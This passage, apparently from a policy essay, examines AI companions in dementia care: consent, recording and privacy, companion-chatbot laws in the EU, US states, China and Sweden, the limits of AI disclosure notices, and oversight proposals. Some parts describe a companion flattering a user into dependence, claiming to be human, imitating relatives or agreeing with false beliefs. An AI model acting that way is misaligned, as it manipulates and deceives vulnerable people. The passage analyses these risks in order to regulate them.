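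If Joan turns to the wall at two in the morning, nobody is there to see it, and the companion's microphone stays on. She can refuse to talk to it, but she cannot show that she objects to the recording, because she neither sees nor hears it. Designers could treat "go away", a long silence or an upset voice as refusal, and have the device end the conversation and switch off the microphone. That would still miss many refusals that a home carer would notice.

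Agreement can also be misleading. If Joan smiles at the voice because she thinks it is her sister, she has agreed to talk to her sister, not to an AI. The companion's designers also made it pleasant and attentive, so her willingness to keep talking partly reflects their skill. Process consent is therefore more reliable as a veto than as permission. If Joan keeps turning away, that is a good reason to stop, but her enjoyment does not settle whether the company may keep the recordings.

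### What recording and conversation add

The companion needs a fuller decision than the cat partly because it collects so much data. *Deploying AI Companions in Elder Care* (Oliveri, 2026), a privacy lawyer's guide for care companies, notes that companions routinely process conversations, patterns of behaviour and guesses about emotions, and advises treating them as high-risk. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions*, official guidance for professionals working with older adults, adds location to the list. It warns that immediate companionship could become a risk in the long term. The speaker in Joan's bedroom will also pick up her home carers, her visitors and her side of phone calls with her doctor, and none of the others will have agreed to it.

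The recordings also make monitoring possible. Alison may want to know whether Joan is awake at three in the morning, and Joan may be glad that somebody does. But Joan is then being observed in her own bedroom, which does not happen with the cat. Tamir suggests collecting only the data that safe and effective care requires, offering separate choices about health, audio and video data, and banning other uses, such as research or sharing with vendors, unless the person or her surrogate agrees. With separate choices, Alison could accept a fall alarm but refuse to have conversations stored.

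The cat can make Joan fond of it, but only the companion could suggest that she change her will, stop a medicine or expect a visitor on Sunday. It could do so by mistake, through flattery that nobody intended, or because its owner earns money from long conversations. The risk can grow with use, which Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, call emergent vulnerability. Someone may start out independent and become dependent through the conversations, so an assessment on the first day would miss the problem.

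Much of the companion's appeal is that it works when no carer is present. If the cat upsets Joan during a home carer's visit, the carer can remove it, but if the companion agrees at midnight that someone has stolen her purse, nobody corrects it until the carer arrives in the morning.

### Rules in force in December 2026

Lawmakers have begun to regulate talking companions, mostly by requiring notices and protecting children. A simple robot cat that purrs when someone strokes it probably falls outside these laws, either because it does not use AI or because it does not hold a conversation.

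| Place | In force | What an adult with dementia gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5 of the AI Act | February 2025 | A ban on AI that exploits her age or disability, if significant harm is likely |
| EU, Article 50 of the AI Act | August 2026 | A notice that she is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| New York | November 2025 | A notice at the start, at most once a day, and every three hours of continued use |
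| California | January 2026 | A notice, if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person |
| Washington State | 2027 | A chatbot that may not claim to be human |
| China | July 2026 | A notice, reminders about time, an emergency contact and guidance for older users |
| Sweden | Guideline from 2014 | Advice to staff to be truthful about what a robot can do |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the strongest of these rules on paper. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, where the objective or effect is to materially distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because the effect is enough, good intentions are not a defence. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

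The threshold is high, however. If a companion sounded hurt whenever Joan said goodnight, and she lost sleep for weeks and became ill, a regulator could argue that the threshold was met. If it merely let her believe that it was her sister, and she was content, there would be no obvious harm. A regulator would also have to show that the company exploited her dementia, although the company may not know that she has it. Teo and colleagues argue that the AI Act is poorly suited to companions because the harm builds up gradually within a relationship and may involve no clear intention.

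Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, notes that it took effect even though penalties under the Act's rules for high-risk AI are on hold.

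The duty does not apply if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that she was dealing with AI, but Joan is not such a person. This is partly corrected by a recital to the Act, under which companies should consider the characteristics of vulnerable groups if they also intend the system for those groups. A companion sold for dementia care therefore needs a better notice than a general chatbot that Joan happens to use.

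The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that the Commission's draft guidelines ruled out notices buried in terms and conditions, and vague words such as "assistant". The draft recommended plain language combined with audio cues and a visual indicator that stays on. According to the privacy company TrustArc, the final version calls for special consideration for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and requires a notice no later than the first interaction.

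Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Ten add protections for minors, such as limits on emotional manipulation. None has a comparable set of protections for adults with cognitive impairment.

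New York's law covers programs that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue, much as Joan's companion does. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's law lets injured users sue, but its notice requirement has the same weakness as the European one: it depends on whether the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person. California also requires a reminder every three hours, but only for users the company knows to be minors. Washington's law will be the most useful to someone like Joan because it forbids chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states ban this only in conversations with minors. New Jersey, where Thongbue Wongbandue lived, is not among the twelve states.

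The newest laws also concern children. In September, California's governor signed Adam's Law, which requires companies either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). New York followed on 28 October with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans 12 chatbot behaviours with minors, including flattery and simulated emotional relationships, but companies can keep those features for users who prove that they are adults (Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*). If Joan could manage an age check, she would pass it, and the chatbot could then flatter her. If a company applied the children's rules to everyone, she would have more protection, but so would older people who do not need it and may resent it.

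China's rules, which took effect on 15 July, are the only ones in the table that have special provisions for older users. The Interim Measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains. The measures, which the law firm City-Yuwa has translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), encourage using the technology to provide companionship for older people. They ban excessive flattery that creates emotional dependence and damages users' real relationships. Companies must give older users guidance on healthy use and prominent warnings of the risks, and respond promptly when they ask for help.

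Several of the general provisions would help Joan too. Companies must collect the details of a guardian or emergency contact, and alert that person if a user is clearly in danger of suicide or is suffering a major financial loss. They may not pass conversations to third parties without her explicit consent, unless the law provides otherwise. They must end the conversation promptly when she asks by voice, and may not try to keep her talking. Where possible, they must announce in advance if they are going to close the service. The penalties are small. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, and it applies only if the violation endangers people's lives or health and does actual harm.

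The draft would have banned systems from imitating an older user's relatives, as *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reported in February. The final text bans virtual relatives only for minors, so a company may offer Joan an imitation of Alison. A Chinese law article, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026), criticises the Measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups and proposes adding a person's mental condition. Under the Measures, a 52-year-old with early-onset dementia may get none of the extra protection that an alert 85-year-old receives.

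Redmalm and colleagues cite a Swedish guideline specifically on robots in care, from a 2014 report by the national council on medical ethics, an advisory body. It calls for strict truthfulness about what a robot can do. The guideline is not law, but Swedish law protects the values behind it, such as patients' autonomy and integrity. Redmalm and colleagues report that few of Denmark's many dementia guidelines discuss ethics in depth, and that Norway's dementia strategy gives no advice on deception. They consider British guidance, such as the Newcastle rules, among the most elaborate in Europe, though it permits some lies. So a nurse who told Joan that the cat had already eaten could be following good practice in Newcastle but breaching the guideline in Stockholm.

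### Can a notice work for someone who forgets it?

Most of these laws rely on notices, which work only if the user can understand and remember them. Suppose Joan understands the notice but forgets it after ten minutes. Under New York's law, she would hear it at the start of a conversation and again three hours later, so she would know she was talking to an AI for about 6% of the time. To keep her informed throughout, the companion would have to give the notice 18 times in those three hours. That would make it a poor companion, and on a bad evening the notice might shock her each time.

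Repeating the notice that a companion is a computer program does not help someone who cannot understand it. A person with dementia may be able to repeat "this is a computer program" and then ask the program whether it is warm enough. They may also understand the words on a screen but not connect them with the voice in their bedroom. No published study seems to have tested whether people with dementia understand or remember such notices, although many laws depend on them.

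Notices still have some value in showing Alison and the home carers what the device is. They may also help a person who still has doubts, if the answer comes when she asks. Washington's ban on claiming to be human meets this need better than a timed notice, because it applies whenever Joan asks whether she is talking to a person. But the ban does not quite amount to a duty to answer truthfully, since a chatbot could comply by changing the subject.

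Designers can also use cues that do not depend on memory. A voice that always sounds slightly artificial, or a light that stays on while the device is recording, reminds Joan that she is talking to a machine or being recorded each time she notices it. The draft European guidelines suggested such cues. These cues may also fail, since some people explained away the hard body under a robot cat's fur. Researchers could test them by asking users with dementia, at unannounced moments, who they are talking to. A regulator could then require a particular result on this test instead of prescribing the wording of a disclosure.

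When no cue works, the only remaining protection is to restrict what the companion does. If it cannot invite Joan anywhere, ask about her money or imitate Alison, her false belief is less dangerous. That belief may still be an affront to her dignity, so these restrictions cannot replace a decision about whether she should have the companion.

### Proposals for oversight

The simplest proposal is to assess each person before she gets a companion. For the cat, a home carer could do this in a few minutes and put a note in Joan's care plan. For the chatbot, the assessor would need to test her capacity, find out what she misses and what frightens her, check her hearing, and ask whether she has delusions that it might encourage. Tamir argues that assessors must re-evaluate capacity over time because dementia is progressive. Teo's point about emergent vulnerability is another reason to repeat the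 assessment, since the companion, as well as the disease, may change Joan.

Care homes could build this into the reviews they already hold. In private homes it would be much harder, because Alison can order the speaker online and nobody has a duty to visit. A company could ask a few screening questions when a customer signs up, but it would lose a sale whenever the answers ruled someone out.

Another proposal is to make one named person responsible. Tamir argues that since robots are not moral agents in the full sense, their developers and the people who deploy them must answer for any harm. In a care home, a named staff member would have to check on the companion and be able to switch it off. China's emergency contact is a weaker version, because the company must call the contact, who then has no duty to act. For Joan the contact would be Alison. That works if Alison is honest, but a relative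 who was taking Joan's money would be the first to hear if she complained that it was missing. A second contact with no financial interest, such as a social worker, would reduce that risk.

Singer and Sheehan describe an alternative in the Chinese draft, which would have required a human employee to take over the conversation if a user clearly mentioned self-harm. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. This seems especially likely for Joan, who would hear her friend's voice replaced by someone else's in the middle of the night. The final text requires companies to intervene and call the contact, but does not specify a human takeover.

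Most oversight depends on somebody knowing what the companion says, which conflicts with Joan's privacy. Alison could have access to more or less of the companion's words.

| What Alison receives | What she might catch | What Joan gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Almost anything, including a plan to travel | All privacy in what she tells the companion |
| Summaries | Changes in mood or habits, if the summaries are accurate | Much of that privacy |
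| Alerts only | Dangers that the company has chosen to detect | Little, until an alert goes out |
| Nothing | Only what Joan mentions herself | Nothing to Alison, though the company may still keep the recordings |

Families will be tempted to read full transcripts, especially after cases like Wongbandue's. But people with dementia are still adults, and some of what Joan says at night she would never say to her daughter. She may also complain about Alison, or about a home carer who handles her roughly, and neither of them should read those complaints. ElliQ tells relatives what a user says only with the user's explicit permission. That is a good default while Joan can give permission, but it stops working when she can't, which is another reason to ask her early.

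Alerts are probably the best compromise for Joan, provided that the company also keeps full logs for a limited period and releases them to an independent person when something goes wrong. Without logs, nobody could find out what the companion told her, and the company could not show that it had behaved properly. This arrangement depends on the company detecting the right things. An alert for suicidal remarks would not have caught an invitation to a flat in New York. The companion's own false statements ought to trigger an alert as well.

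Families and staff also need to agree in advance when to stop using the companion. Reasonable triggers include repeatedly refusing it, distress during or after use, and refusing to eat or sleep without it. If the companion talks, triggers can also include giving it financial details, planning to meet it, or turning away visitors to talk to it. Time limits are easier to automate, but they also cut off people who are enjoying themselves.

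Stopping can also cause harm, since Joan may grieve for the companion or think it has abandoned her. Except in an emergency, it would be kinder to shorten the conversations over a few weeks while somebody visits more often. The stopping rule should therefore include who will visit, and if nobody can, Alison should consider that before she plugs the speaker in.

The last group of proposals would stop care providers from using companions to replace staff. The policy article *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* calls for safeguards against substituting technology for human care. China's Measures forbid companies to make replacing social interaction a goal of their service, but the rule binds the companion's maker, not the care home that buys it. Tamir suggests that health insurers might one day offer a choice between expensive human care and cheaper care by machines. If that happened,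 people with less money would get the machines, however carefully somebody had assessed them.

A workable rule for care homes would exclude robots and AI companions from staffing calculations and require homes to record how much time each resident spends with people before and after a companion arrives. A fall in that time would prompt a review. Staff could record time in the same room as time together, but inspectors could compare the records with the rota. The rule would also need to cover home care, where a council might otherwise cancel someone's evening visit after reading that they had talked happily to their companion all week.
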